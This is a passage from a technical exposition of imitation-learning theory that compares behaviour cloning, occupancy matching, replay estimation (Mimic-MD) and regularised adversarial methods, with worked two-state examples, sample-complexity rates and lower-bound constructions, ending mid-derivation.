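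It also matters that the bad states are absorbing. In the ten-state row, suppose $b$ had an exit leading to the state with recorded frequency 0.4, and the data had the same four frequencies at the next two steps. A learner that took the wrong action in a missing state would have a loss 0.08 higher at the next step, while in $b$. One step later, it would be in the over-represented state more often, and its loss would be 0.12 lower. The wrong action would therefore lower the total loss by 0.04 but reduce the reward by two units each time the learner took it. So an action that leads back to recorded states doesn't always fit best.

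### Where the wrong action leads

In the two-state task, the expert visits both states, and the wrong action a2 leads to state 2. If the data over-represent state 2, a learner that copies the expert visits it less often than the data indicate, and taking a2 reduces this shortfall. In the class with bad states, a wrong action leads only to states with a recorded frequency of zero, where the learner can never have a shortfall. Matching the later steps therefore favours the expert's action in this class, but can favour a2 in the two-state task.

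Whether the state is in the data matters less. Suppose that, by a rare chance, none of the 100 demonstrations in the two-state task starts in state 2. Step 1 then favours neither action there. In 46% of such datasets, more than half of the demonstrations are in state 2 from step 2 onwards, and matching takes a2 there at least some of the time. In the rest, it takes the expert's action. The coin tosses between steps 1 and 2 determine its choice, although they contain no information about the expert's action in state 2.

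A task can also lie between these two cases. Change the two-state task so that a2 leads to a bad absorbing state with probability $\beta$ and to state 2 otherwise. Let $x$ be the probability that the learner starts in state 2 and takes a2. Its later probability of being in state 2 is $\tfrac12+x(\tfrac12-\beta)$, so a2 reduces the shortfall whenever $\beta$ is below one half. In the 60–40 dataset with ten starts in state 2, choosing a2 adds $2x$ to the loss at step 1 and removes $x(1-2\beta)$ at each later step. Matching therefore takes a2 when $(H-1)(1-2\beta)>2$:

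| Chance that a2 leads to the bad state | Shortest horizon at which matching takes a2 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 12 |
| 0.45 | 22 |
| 0.5 or more | never |

A wrong action can lead 40% of the time to a state the expert never visits and still fit the expert data better than the expert's action does. The learner avoids the wrong action at every horizon only if that action leads to state 2 no more often than the expert's action does.

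This limits how far the locomotion result extends. Xu and colleagues note that their analysis also covers tasks with several safe actions, as long as the reward depends only on the state. All good states in their class of tasks have the same reward, so a learner loses no reward by visiting them in the wrong proportions. A robot that can stay upright while walking either quickly or slowly, but gets more reward for walking quickly, is closer to the two-state task. If the demonstrations happen to contain too much slow walking, matching may reproduce it.

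Training a policy with each method and keeping the better one can still leave a larger gap than the data and the transitions make necessary. Swamy and colleagues give the example of an environment where a coin toss at the start decides whether the learner faces the task that is hard for cloning or the one that is hard for matching. Both methods lose reward at their worst-case rates on this mixture.

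## Replay estimation: using a simulator to correct the expert's estimated occupancy

A learner that knows the transitions can estimate its target by simulation instead of relying only on the recorded frequencies. If the demonstrations contain a deterministic expert's action in some state, the learner can replay that action in a simulator as often as it likes and measure where it leads. It needs raw counts only for episodes that pass through a state with no recorded action. Rajaraman and colleagues used this idea in the Mimic-MD algorithm in 2020, and Swamy and colleagues extended it in 2022 under the name replay estimation. In finite problems, both have a worst-case gap of order $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$, which is smaller than cloning's by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

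### Mimic-MD

Knowing the transitions does not by itself tell the learner what to do in a missing state. All policies that copy every recorded action fit the demonstrations equally well, and the worst of them has cloning's gap of order $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$. Mimic-MD chooses between them by their effect on later states, in four steps:

1. Split the $N$ demonstrations at random into two halves, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
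2. Consider only policies that take the recorded action at every state and step in $D_1$.
3. Call a trajectory covered up to step $t$ if $D_1$ contains each of its states so far at the same step. For every step and state-action pair, compute the share of trajectories in $D_2$ that contain the pair at that step and are not covered.
4. Use the transitions to compute the same quantity for each candidate policy, and choose the policy with the smallest sum of absolute differences.

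Covered trajectories need no matching. Every candidate takes the expert's actions along them, so it produces them exactly as often as the expert does. The whole imitation gap comes from the uncovered ones:

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\le\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\Big|\Pr\nolimits_{\pi^E}[s_t=s,a_t=a,\text{ uncovered}]-\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}[s_t=s,a_t=a,\text{ uncovered}]\Big|.$$

The learner can compute the second probability for any policy. It has to estimate the first, because it does not know what the expert does in states missing from $D_1$. It can't use the trajectories in $D_1$ for this estimate, since none of them visits a missing state and the count would always be zero. Counts from $D_2$ are correct on average because $D_2$ is independent of $D_1$. Rajaraman and colleagues suspect that an algorithm could work without the split, but their proof uses it.

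As a function of the policy's action probabilities, the loss in the last step is a polynomial of degree up to $H$, and minimising such functions is hard in general. The 2021 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues avoids the problem by treating the occupancy measure itself as the unknown. The flow equations are linear in it, and so is the requirement to copy the actions in $D_1$. A linear program can therefore find the best policy in polynomial time. (The program as printed compares the whole occupancy measure with all the counts in $D_2$. Mimic-MD's actual objective uses only the uncovered part of each. Subtracting the covered part keeps the program linear, because that part is the same for every candidate.)

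### Membership oracles and prefix weights

In a large or continuous state space, the learner may never see the same state twice, so almost every new trajectory would count as uncovered. Swamy and colleagues replace the test of whether a state is in $D_1$ with a membership oracle, a function $\mathcal M(s,t)$ between 0 and 1 that should be high where the cloned policy probably agrees with the expert. In a finite problem, it can be 1 for states that $D_1$ contains at step $t$ and 0 for all others, as in Mimic-MD.

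Replay estimation first trains a cloned policy and a membership oracle on $D_1$. It then runs the cloned policy in the simulator $N_{\text{replay}}$ times. At each step $t$, every trajectory, simulated or recorded, has a prefix weight

$$\mathcal P_t=\prod_{t'=1}^{t}\mathcal M(s_{t'},t').$$

The learner uses these weights to estimate the expert's average of any test function $f$:

$$\widehat E(f)=\mathbb E_{\text{replay}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^H f_t(s_t,a_t)\,\mathcal P_t\Big]+\mathbb E_{D_2}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^H f_t(s_t,a_t)\,(1-\mathcal P_t)\Big].$$

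Finally, it solves the usual matching game with $\widehat E(f)$ in place of the raw average. The weights in the two terms add up to one, so if the cloned policy agreed with the expert wherever $\mathcal P_t$ is positive, the estimate would be correct on average. (The paper's appendix prints $1-\mathcal P_t$ in both terms and ends the product at step $t-1$. Its main algorithm has the version above, which is the correct one: $f_t$ depends on the action at step $t$, so the state at that step has to count too.)

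The weight has to depend on the whole path to the current state, even when $D_1$ contains that state. Suppose the expert starts in a state C in 20% of episodes and always moves from there to A. $D_1$ contains A and B at step 2 but lacks C at step 1, and the cloned policy guesses an action in C that leads to B. If the weight depended only on the current state, the simulation would place 20% of episodes in B when they should be in A. With prefix weights, these episodes have weight zero from C onwards, and the estimate uses the trajectories in $D_2$ that start in C instead.

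When the oracle's values are strictly between 0 and 1, their product can shrink quickly. If $\mathcal M$ is 0.99 at every step, the prefix weight is 0.37 after 100 steps and below 0.01 after 500, so the estimate for the later part of a long episode depends mostly on raw counts.

### The two-state task with a corrected target

In the 60–40 dataset from the two-state task, ten of the 100 demonstrations start in state 2. Suppose five of these are in $D_1$. The cloned policy then takes a1 in both states at step 1, and in the simulator a1 leads to each state with probability 0.5. With enough simulated episodes, or by direct calculation, the target frequency is 0.5 for each state at every later step. $D_2$ contributes nothing because $D_1$ covers all of $D_2$'s trajectories.

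Copying the expert now has a loss of 0, down from 1.8 against the raw frequencies. Always taking a2 in state 2 at step 1 still has a loss of 1.1. The learner no longer gains by deviating from the expert, because the 60–40 split does not affect the target.

The correction can fail only if none of the 50 demonstrations in $D_1$ starts in state 2, which has probability $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$. No policy loses more than 0.45 on this task, so the average gap is at most 0.0023, compared with 0.142 for matching the raw frequencies. (Cloning on all 100 demonstrations does better still.)

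When $D_1$ lacks the state, a smaller version of the original failure can occur. Suppose five demonstrations in $D_2$ start in state 2 and three of them are in state 2 from step 2 onwards. The simulated episodes that start in state 1 contribute 0.45 to each state, and $D_2$ contributes 0.04 to state 1 and 0.06 to state 2. The target is therefore 0.49 for state 1 and 0.51 for state 2. For $H=10$, the learner fits this target best by taking a2 on a fifth of its visits to state 2 at step 1, and its gap is 0.09.

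$D_2$ contains five recordings of the expert taking a1 there, but the algorithm uses them only as counts. Requiring Mimic-MD to also copy the actions in $D_2$ would prevent the mistake. This would not weaken the guarantee, because the proof only requires the expert's policy to remain among the candidates.

The number of simulated episodes also matters. With 100, the simulated frequencies fluctuate as much as the demonstrations did, and the average gap is again 0.142. With 10,000, the gap is about 0.018. In general, the simulation adds an error of order $H/\sqrt{N_{\text{replay}}}$, ignoring logarithms. Keeping this error below $H^{3/2}/N$ takes more than $N^2/H$ simulated episodes, which is a million for 10,000 demonstrations and 100 steps. In a small finite problem, the learner can instead compute the frequencies exactly from the flow equation.

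### A target that does not sum to one

If neither half of the data contains state 2 at step 1, the target frequencies at later steps are 0.45 and 0.45. The simulated episodes that start in state 2 have no weight, and $D_2$ contains no episodes that start there. Every action in state 2 then fits equally well, so the later coin tosses no longer determine which one the learner chooses.

On other tasks, such a tie can allow a mistake that plain matching avoids. Suppose a2 led to a bad absorbing state, as in the tasks modelled on locomotion. A learner using plain matching would then take the expert's action, because the raw frequencies of the good states sum to one. The combined target sums to only 0.9, so a learner that is in the bad state 10% of the time has the same loss as one that copies the expert, and the choice between them depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

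Rescaling the target at each step so that it sums to one would break this tie in favour of the expert's action. Rescaling can at most double the target's distance from the expert's true occupancy measure, so the order of the guarantee would stay the same. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm does not rescale the target.

### Where the rate comes from

The calculation needs two quantities: the probability that raw counts still have to cover, and the error they make on it. By the missing-mass bound, the expert is in a state missing from $D_1$ with average probability at most $2|\mathcal S|/(eN)$ at each step, since $D_1$ has $N/2$ demonstrations. An episode is uncovered at step $t$ if this has happened at any step so far. Adding up the probabilities gives

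$$\mathbb E[U_t]\le\frac{2|\mathcal S|\,t}{eN},$$

where $U_t$ is the probability that an expert episode is uncovered by step $t$.

For plain matching, the state probabilities sum to one and the error is of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$. On uncovered trajectories they sum to only $U_t$, and $D_2$ has $N/2$ demonstrations, so the same argument bounds the expected sum of absolute errors by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2|\mathcal S|\,U_t}{N}}.$$

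Since $U_t$ is itself of order $|\mathcal S|t/N$, this error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{N}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|\,t}{N}}=\frac{|\mathcal S|\sqrt t}{N}.$$

The sum of $\sqrt t$ over $H$ steps is about $\tfrac23H^{3/2}$, so the average gap is of order $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$. One factor of $1/\sqrt N$ comes from the small probability of uncovered trajectories, and the other comes from the sampling error in counting them. When $N$ is so small that the bound on $U_t$ exceeds one, the usual matching rate of order $H\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$ applies instead.

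With the constants kept, this argument bounds the average gap by about $0.81\,|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$ for long episodes. Rajaraman and colleagues give a larger constant. For 12 states, 50 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 0.35, compared with 0.56 for cloning and 1.66 for matching. By the last step, at most 4.4% of expert episodes are uncovered on average. With these constants, cloning has the smaller bound for episodes of up to 18 steps.

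### The three rates compared

The following table ignores constants and the number of states, and uses a horizon of 100.

| Demonstrations $N$ | Cloning, $H^2/N$ | Matching, $H/\sqrt N$ | Replay, $H^{3/2}/N$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

At 10,000 demonstrations, cloning and matching have the same rate, and replay's is ten times smaller. Replay always improves on cloning by a factor of $\sqrt H$ and on matching by $\sqrt{N/H}$, so it is better than matching once $N$ exceeds $H$, or $|\mathcal S|H$ if the number of states is included. An appendix remark in Swamy and colleagues' paper gives the condition as $N\gtrsim\sqrt H$, which is too weak. With 20 demonstrations and 100 steps, that condition holds, but replay's rate, $H^{3/2}/N$, is 50 and matching's, $H/\sqrt N$, is about 22.

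Swamy and colleagues also express replay's rate as matching's rate multiplied by $\sqrt{g/H}$, where $g$ is cloning's rate. In the row for 10,000 demonstrations, cloning loses about 1% of the maximum return, so replay's rate is a tenth of matching's. This relation also explains how replay can beat both methods on the task where a coin toss decides which method's worst case the learner faces.

### Three states are enough to force the $H^{3/2}$ factor

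For learners that know the transitions, the 2020 paper proved a lower bound of order only $|\mathcal S|H/N$. The proof uses a task made of isolated absorbing states, where a learner that starts in a state missing from the expert's demonstrations has to guess at every step. This left a gap of a factor of $\sqrt H$ between Mimic-MD's guarantee and the lower bound.

In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues removed this difference with a three-state task. Every episode starts in state 2. From states 2 and 3, the agent moves to state 1 with probability $1/N$ and otherwise stays where it is, regardless of its action. In state 1, action a1 leads to state 2 and action a2 leads to state 3. The reward is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. A separate fair coin toss for each step, made before any demonstrations, fixes the expert's action in state 1, so the expert is deterministic but its choices follow no pattern.

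The expert is in state 1 with probability about $1/N$ at each step after the first, so $N$ demonstrations contain about one visit to state 1 per step on average. At about 37% of the steps, the demonstrations contain no visit, so the learner does not know the expert's action there. Each of these unknown actions sends probability mass of about $1/N$ to either state 2 or state 3, where most of it stays until the end of the episode.

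By step $t$ there are about $0.37t$ unknown coin tosses. Their sum typically differs from its mean by order $\sqrt t$, so the expert's probability of being in state 2 is uncertain by order $\sqrt t/N$. The errors at different steps don't cancel, because the same early decisions affect all of them, so over the episode they add up to order $H^{3/2}/N$.

More precisely, a decision at step $i$ affects about $H-i$ later rewards. The standard deviation of the expert's return, given the data, is therefore about

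$$\frac1N\sqrt{\frac{0.37}{4}\cdot\frac{H^3}{3}}\approx\frac{0.18\,H^{3/2}}{N},$$

or 0.018 for 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations. The constant is small, so this is a result about growth with $H$ more than about the size of the loss.

The proof turns this into a bound on every learner by drawing two experts independently from all those consistent with the data. Their returns usually differ by an amount of order $H^{3/2}/N$, so no policy can have a return close to both. The learner's return therefore differs from the true expert's by this order with constant probability. The learner might do better than the expert, but since it sees no rewards, it would act the same way if every reward $r$ were replaced by $1-r$. Gains would then become losses, so under at least one of the two reward functions, the learner's return is lower than the expert's by this order with constant probability.

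The theorem requires $H\ge2$, $N\ge7$ and $N\ge6H$. The last condition means that the expected number of visits to state 1 per episode is less than $1/6$, so the effects of most decisions last until the episode ends.

### How optimal replay is

For learners that know the transitions, this makes $H^{3/2}/N$ the best possible order for a guarantee that holds with high probability on every task with at least three states. The bound has no factor of $|\mathcal S|$. In the earlier task with isolated states, the gap can grow linearly with the number of states, but it has a lower power of $H$.

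The lower bound concerns the loss on the learner's one dataset. In the three-state task, a learner that guesses evenly gains as much as it loses on average over the random experts. The 2021 paper left open whether some learner can have an average gap of order $|\mathcal S|H/N$ on every task. It showed that for any one state at any one step, a learner can match the expert's probability on average to within order $1/N$, whatever the horizon. But the policy depends on the chosen state, so this does not give a single policy that works for every state.

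With two states the barrier disappears, so Mimic-MD's gap there is only of order $H\log H/N$. If one state is missing from the data at some step, the other has nearly all the probability, and the raw frequencies are off by only about $1/N$, up to logarithmic factors. Propagating this estimate through the known transitions doesn't increase its error. With three states, the missing one can be rare while the other two share the remaining probability almost equally, and the raw counts estimate that split only to within about $1/\sqrt N$.

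The construction also depends on an expert that does not choose its actions to maximise the reward. An expert that maximised the reward in the three-state task would always take a1 in state 1, and a learner that knew this could infer the whole policy from one recorded visit. For a closely related four-state task, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose gap is of order $H\log(NH)/N$ with probability 0.99 if the expert is optimal for the true reward. No policy can do better than an optimal expert, so the gap is never negative, and a small average gap means that large gaps are rare. If the expert were not optimal, large positive and negative gaps could cancel in the average.

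### Random experts and inaccurate simulators

If the expert is stochastic, the simulation reproduces the sampling errors in the cloned policy's action frequencies, no matter how many episodes the learner runs. For such experts, the 2020 paper gives no better guarantee with known transitions than the one for cloning.

The simulator also has to be accurate, but how much its errors matter depends on whether the learner measures its own frequencies in the simulator or in the real environment. Suppose that in the two-state task the simulator moves the agent to state 2 with probability 0.55 after a1, instead of 0.5. If the learner measures its own frequencies in this simulator, copying the expert still fits the target perfectly and the error does no harm. If it measures them in the real environment, it is in state 2 only half the time when it copies the expert. With $q=0.1$ and $H=10$, it then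 always takes a2 in state 2 at step 1, which matches the target of 0.55 exactly at the later steps and gives a gap of 0.45. More simulation would not fix this, because it would only estimate the same wrong target more precisely.

These errors can accumulate in longer problems. If every transition distribution is off by at most $\eta$ in TV distance, the simulated state distribution at step $t$ can be off by $(t-1)\eta$, which adds up to about $H^2\eta/2$ over an episode. For 100 steps, keeping this total below 0.1 requires $\eta$ to be below about 0.00002. The 2020 paper shows that Mimic-MD tolerates approximate transitions as long as the resulting policy is nearly optimal for the true objective. If the policy's loss on that objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the bound on the gap rises by an amount of order $\varepsilon$.

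### Beyond finite state spaces

The general guarantee for replay estimation depends on two kinds of error in the membership oracle. With unlimited simulation, and ignoring logarithmic factors, Swamy and colleagues bound the gap by a constant times

$$H\sum_{t=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\big[\mathcal M(s_t,t)\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi^E_t,\pi^{BC}_t)\big]\;+\;H\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\big[1-\mathcal M(s_t,t)\big]}\;+\;\frac HN.$$

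The theorem as stated omits the factor $H$ in the last term, but the proof includes it. The theorem assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that the true reward is among the test functions.

The first term is the error from relying on the cloned policy where it is wrong, and the second is the error from using raw counts. If $\mathcal M$ is 1 everywhere, the target is the cloned policy's own occupancy measure, and the bound is the same as for cloning. If $\mathcal M$ is 0 everywhere, the method is plain matching on $D_2$.

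The two errors do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that $H=100$ and $N=10{,}000$, and that at each step the cloned policy is wrong in states with a total probability of 0.001. If the oracle is 1 in those states, the first term is 10. If it is 0 there and 1 elsewhere, the first term is 0 and the second is about 0.32. The oracle should therefore be cautious, but it also has to identify the states where the cloned policy is wrong, and a low overall error rate does not show which states those are.

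For policies with parameters, Swamy and colleagues make this possible with three assumptions. The expert takes the action with the highest score $f_\theta(s,a)$ for some unknown parameter vector $\theta$ at each step. They assume that:

- a change of size $x$ in the parameters changes each score by at most $Lx$
- the training procedure recovers the expert's parameters to within a distance $\mathcal E$
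- few states are close to a decision boundary, so that the best action's score leads the next best by at least $\eta$ with probability at least $e^{-\mu\eta}$, for every $\eta$ up to $1/\mu$

The oracle is then 1 if the cloned policy's chosen action scores at least $2L\mathcal E$ higher than every other action, and 0 otherwise. Replacing the learned parameters with the expert's lowers the leading score by at most $L\mathcal E$ and raises any other score by at most $L\mathcal E$. This can't reverse a lead of $2L\mathcal E$ or more, so the cloned policy agrees with the expert wherever the oracle is 1. The first term of the bound is therefore zero.

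The third assumption, known as a margin condition, limits the probability of the remaining states to about $2\mu L\mathcal E$ at each step. Substituting this into the second term gives a gap of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\mu L\,\mathcal E}{N}},$$

again ignoring logarithms. If $\mathcal E$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, this has the same dependence on $H$ and $N$ as in finite problems. For linear scores with $d$ parameters, Swamy and colleagues show that $\mathcal E$ is of order $d/N$ under regularity conditions on the states, and they obtain a gap of order $H^{3/2}d^{5/4}/N$.

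An example in their paper shows that recovering the parameters is a stronger requirement than predicting the expert's actions. The expert chooses between two actions according to the sign of $\theta\cdot s$, where $\theta$ has $d$ coordinates. Only the states $(1,0,\dots,0)$ and $(-1,0,\dots,0)$ occur, with equal probability. A few demonstrations are enough to predict the expert's action perfectly in both, so cloning would have no gap. But the last $d-1$ coordinates of $\theta$ never affect an action, so no amount of data can determine them.

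In this example $\mathcal E$ does not shrink as $N$ grows, and the bound falls only as $1/\sqrt N$ even though the task is trivial. Swamy and colleagues leave open whether accurate prediction alone is enough for the faster rate.

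## Regularised losses and restricted reward classes

Replay estimation corrects the target without changing the loss. A learner can instead keep the raw recorded frequencies and change the loss, either by giving the discriminator fewer test functions or by penalising the ones it uses. Both changes limit how much sampling error can affect the loss, but neither reliably stops the learner from taking the wrong action on the two-state task.

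### How the set of test functions limits sampling error

TV matching compares the learner with the data under every function between 0 and 1. If the designer instead lists $F$ candidate rewards for each step, the learner minimises the largest amount by which its return falls below the average return in the data under any candidate.

For one candidate at one step, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the recorded average misses the true one by more than $x$ to $2e^{-2Nx^2}$. Adding this up over $F$ candidates and $H$ steps, and then using the same triangle inequality as for TV matching, gives a gap of at most

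$$H\sqrt{\frac{2\log(20FH)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 90%. Swamy and colleagues state a bound of the same form, of order $H\sqrt{\log F/N}$ apart from a logarithm of $H$ and of the failure probability.

For 10,000 demonstrations and 10 steps, the bound is 0.39 with 10 candidates, 0.49 with 1,000 and 0.62 with a million. The same formula applies to TV matching, whose worst test function takes only the values 0 and 1. A task with 100 states and two actions has $2^{200}$ such functions at each step, which gives a bound of 1.70.

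With a single candidate, the recorded average is a constant that the learner cannot influence. Minimising the shortfall then means maximising a known reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. In the 60–40 dataset, this learner takes a1 and earns the full 4.5. (The formula still gives a positive bound at $F=1$, because it counts two sampling errors that cancel exactly when there is only one reward.)

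Adding a second candidate reward is enough to bring the failure back. Suppose the designer knows that one of the two states gives a reward from step 2 onwards, but not which one. Let $x$ be the probability that the learner starts in state 2 and takes a2. Its shortfall is $(H-1)(x/2-\delta)$ if state 1 gives the reward and $(H-1)(\delta-x/2)$ if state 2 does. The learner minimises the larger of these by making $x/2$ as close as possible to $\delta$, so it again reproduces the recorded frequency. It makes the same mistakes as under TV matching, and its average gap for $N=100$ and $H=10$ is again 0.142. It makes these mistakes even at $H=2$, because neither candidate penalises a2 at step 1.

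A short list of candidate rewards can still remove the factor that depends on the number of states. In 50 separate copies of the two-state task, each with $q=\tfrac12$, $H=10$ and exactly 100 demonstrations, TV matching fits each copy's coin tosses separately and has an average gap of 0.179. If there are only two candidates, one rewarding state 1 in every copy and the other rewarding state 2 in every copy, the learner only has to match the pooled frequency over 5,000 demonstrations, and its average gap is 0.025.

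The list must contain the true reward or a close approximation to it. If the only candidate in the two-state task rewarded state 2, the learner would always take a2 there and lose $(H-1)q/2$, however many demonstrations it had. If some candidate is within $\xi$ of the true reward everywhere, the gap grows by at most $2H\xi$, which is 2 units of reward for $\xi=0.01$ and 100 steps.

### A bound that depends on the variance of the return

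Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the reward. When returns vary little between episodes, their average is more accurate than the range suggests, and *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* builds this into a guarantee. Its algorithm, MB-AIL, does not know the transitions but can play $K$ episodes without seeing rewards. In each episode it does the following:

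1. It plays its current policy and stores the trajectory.
2. It updates the reward, within a given class $\mathcal R$, so that the demonstrations score higher than its own past episodes. The update rule is a no-regret algorithm, whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed reward.
3. It keeps every transition model whose likelihood on the stored data is close to the highest.
4. It picks the policy and the model that together promise the highest return under the current reward. This optimism makes it explore transitions it is unsure about.

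At the end, it selects one of its $K$ policies at random. The theorem assumes that the total reward of an episode is between 0 and 1 and that the classes contain the true reward, the true transitions and the optimal policy. With high probability, the part of the gap due to the demonstrations is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|}{N}}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{N}.$$

Here $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward across episodes, under the reward in $\mathcal R$ that makes it largest. Bounds with such a variance term are called second-order. This one is also horizon-free, since $H$ appears only in logarithms once total rewards are scaled to 1. A further error term shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$ and depends on how varied the candidate transition models are.

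The variance includes randomness in the environment, so it can be large even if the expert is deterministic. In the two-state task, it is 1/4 once the return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because $\sigma_E^2$ is a maximum over $\mathcal R$, it can also be positive when the variance under the true reward is zero. In the task with the bad state $b$, the expert always earns the full reward, so the variance under the true reward is zero, but $\sigma_E^2$ is positive if $\mathcal R$ also contains a reward for visiting one particular good state.

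### Which method needs fewer demonstrations

For a deterministic expert in a random environment, log-loss cloning needs about $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon$ demonstrations to reach a gap of $\epsilon$, and MB-AIL needs about $\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|/\epsilon^2$. If $\log|\Pi|=100$, $\log|\mathcal R|=2$ and $\sigma_E^2=1/4$, then, ignoring constants, a gap of 0.05 takes 2,000 demonstrations with cloning and 200 with MB-AIL. A gap of 0.001 takes 100,000 with cloning and 500,000 with MB-AIL. MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations when $\epsilon$ is above $\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|/\log|\Pi|$, which is 0.005 here, so a simple reward class helps most when the learner can tolerate a moderate gap.

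*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees* overstates this difference by calling it a fundamental gap between cloning and adversarial imitation. Its survey of earlier results includes MB-TAIL, an adversarial method for finite problems that needs only order $1/\epsilon$ demonstrations from a deterministic expert. Mimic-MD has the same dependence on $\epsilon$ when the transitions are known. MB-AIL's slower rate again comes from using raw averages of the recorded demonstrations as the target.

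The paper also proves that every algorithm needs at least order $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations on some task. The expert in that task chooses actions at random, so the result does not rule out faster rates for deterministic experts. If the environment and all the policies are deterministic, the variance is zero and the number of demonstrations MB-AIL needs also falls to order $1/\epsilon$.

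### Experiments with MB-AIL

A neural-network version was tested on three simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations for each. The table gives average returns over three random seeds. OPT-AIL is an earlier adversarial method that does not learn a transition model.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
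| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL reached its best performance in 60,000 to 120,000 interaction steps, compared with 210,000 to 320,000 for OPT-AIL. These experiments support using a learned model, but they don't test the predicted rates, because the number of demonstrations never changed. The implementation also adds a penalty on steep gradients in the reward network, and the theorem does not cover this penalty.

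One experiment varied the size of each network to check that rewards are simpler than policies. Halving the width of the reward network from 256 to 128 units lowered the return only from 4,170 to 4,110, while reducing the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units lowered it to 705. This suggests that the policy needs a larger network, although a small network may also fail because it is harder to train. The result also complicates the comparison with cloning, since the cloned policy had only 256 units per layer. The matching return of 4,170 suggests that the experiment used Walker2d, in which case cloning did much better than MB-AIL at that width.

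A smaller experiment varied the reward class directly. A simple Q-learning agent, used in place of MB-AIL, moved around a 9×9 grid for 20 steps, with a reward in one corner. It learned from a single expert trajectory, receiving a reward of 1 for each state-action pair in that trajectory. The agent did about as well as cloning when each cell had its own reward, and much better when larger blocks of cells shared one. Sharing makes the reward class smaller, but it also spreads the reward to cells the expert never visited, so the improvement doesn't necessarily come from lower sampling error.

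Cloning improved as the agent's chance of moving in its intended direction rose from 45% to 75%, even though cloning's guarantee does not depend on randomness in the environment. With only one trajectory, a random move can easily take the agent to a cell where it has no action to copy.

### A quadratic penalty on the reward

A designer who cannot shorten the list of rewards can make large rewards costly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, subtract a quadratic penalty from the discriminator's score:

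$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\omega\,\mathbb E_{\pi^E}[r_t^2]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb E_{\pi}[r_t^2]\Big).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\omega$ divides it between states the expert visits and states the learner visits. A second penalty is $\tau$ times the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a fixed reference policy. If the reference is uniformly random, this second penalty rewards the learner for acting unpredictably, as GAIL's entropy term does.

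If the expert visits a state-action pair with probability $e$ and the learner visits it with probability $\ell$, the discriminator's best reward for telling them apart is $(e-\ell)/(\alpha m)$, where $m=\omega e+(1-\omega)\ell$. Unless this reward reaches its limits of −1 and 1, it contributes $(e-\ell)^2/(2\alpha m)$ to the loss. Small differences at common pairs therefore add little to the loss.

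The algorithm plays one episode at a time, plans optimistically with estimated values, and then adjusts the reward slightly. The proof separates planning error from reward-learning error, which includes two kinds of sampling error. Learner sampling error arises because the algorithm estimates the current policy's whole distribution from one episode, and expert sampling error arises because it estimates the expert's distribution from the same $N$ demonstrations throughout training.

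The penalty offsets both. Let $v$ be the mean squared difference between the current reward and any alternative. The expert sampling error in comparing the two is at most about $\sqrt{vL/N}$, where $L$ is the logarithm of the size of the reward class. The penalty subtracts $cv$, with $c$ proportional to $\alpha\omega$. Whatever the value of $v$,

$$\sqrt{\frac{vL}{N}}-cv\;\le\;\frac{L}{4cN}.$$

Without the penalty there is nothing to subtract, and the error remains of order $\sqrt{L/N}$.

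The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The $N$ demonstrations are independent, and every episode starts in the same state.
- Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the reward class is convex.
- The class of value functions contains the result of every one-step backward update that the algorithm might need, a condition called Bellman completeness.
- Finitely many functions approximate the reward, value and exploration-bonus classes to any given accuracy.
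- The expert's KL divergence from the reference policy is finite.

The expert may be stochastic. The regularised gap is the highest score a discriminator can reach against the learned policy minus the lowest score to which a policy can limit the learned reward, with all penalties included. If $\alpha$, $\tau$ and $\omega$ stay fixed and the function classes are not too complex, this gap is of order $1/K+1/N$ with high probability, ignoring logarithms. The paper has no experiments.

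Zhou and colleagues point out that the regularised gap is not the imitation gap and that the fast rate does not carry over directly. A short calculation shows how much is lost. If the true reward is in the class and the reference is uniformly random, then

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\text{regularised gap}+\frac{\alpha H}{2}+\tau H\log|\mathcal A|.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the second term alone is $H/2$, more than the expert's return in the two-state task. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this term but increases the part of the regularised gap due to the demonstrations, which scales as $H\log|\mathcal R|/(\alpha N)$. The two terms balance when $\alpha$ is of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/N}$, which gives a bound of order $H\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/N}$, the same as without the penalty.

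### The two-state task with squared differences

The simplest quadratic loss replaces each absolute difference in the matching loss with its square. Let $w$ be the probability of a2 in state 2 at step 1, and suppose the share of demonstrations starting in state 2 is exactly $q$. If the learner copies the expert at later steps, the loss is

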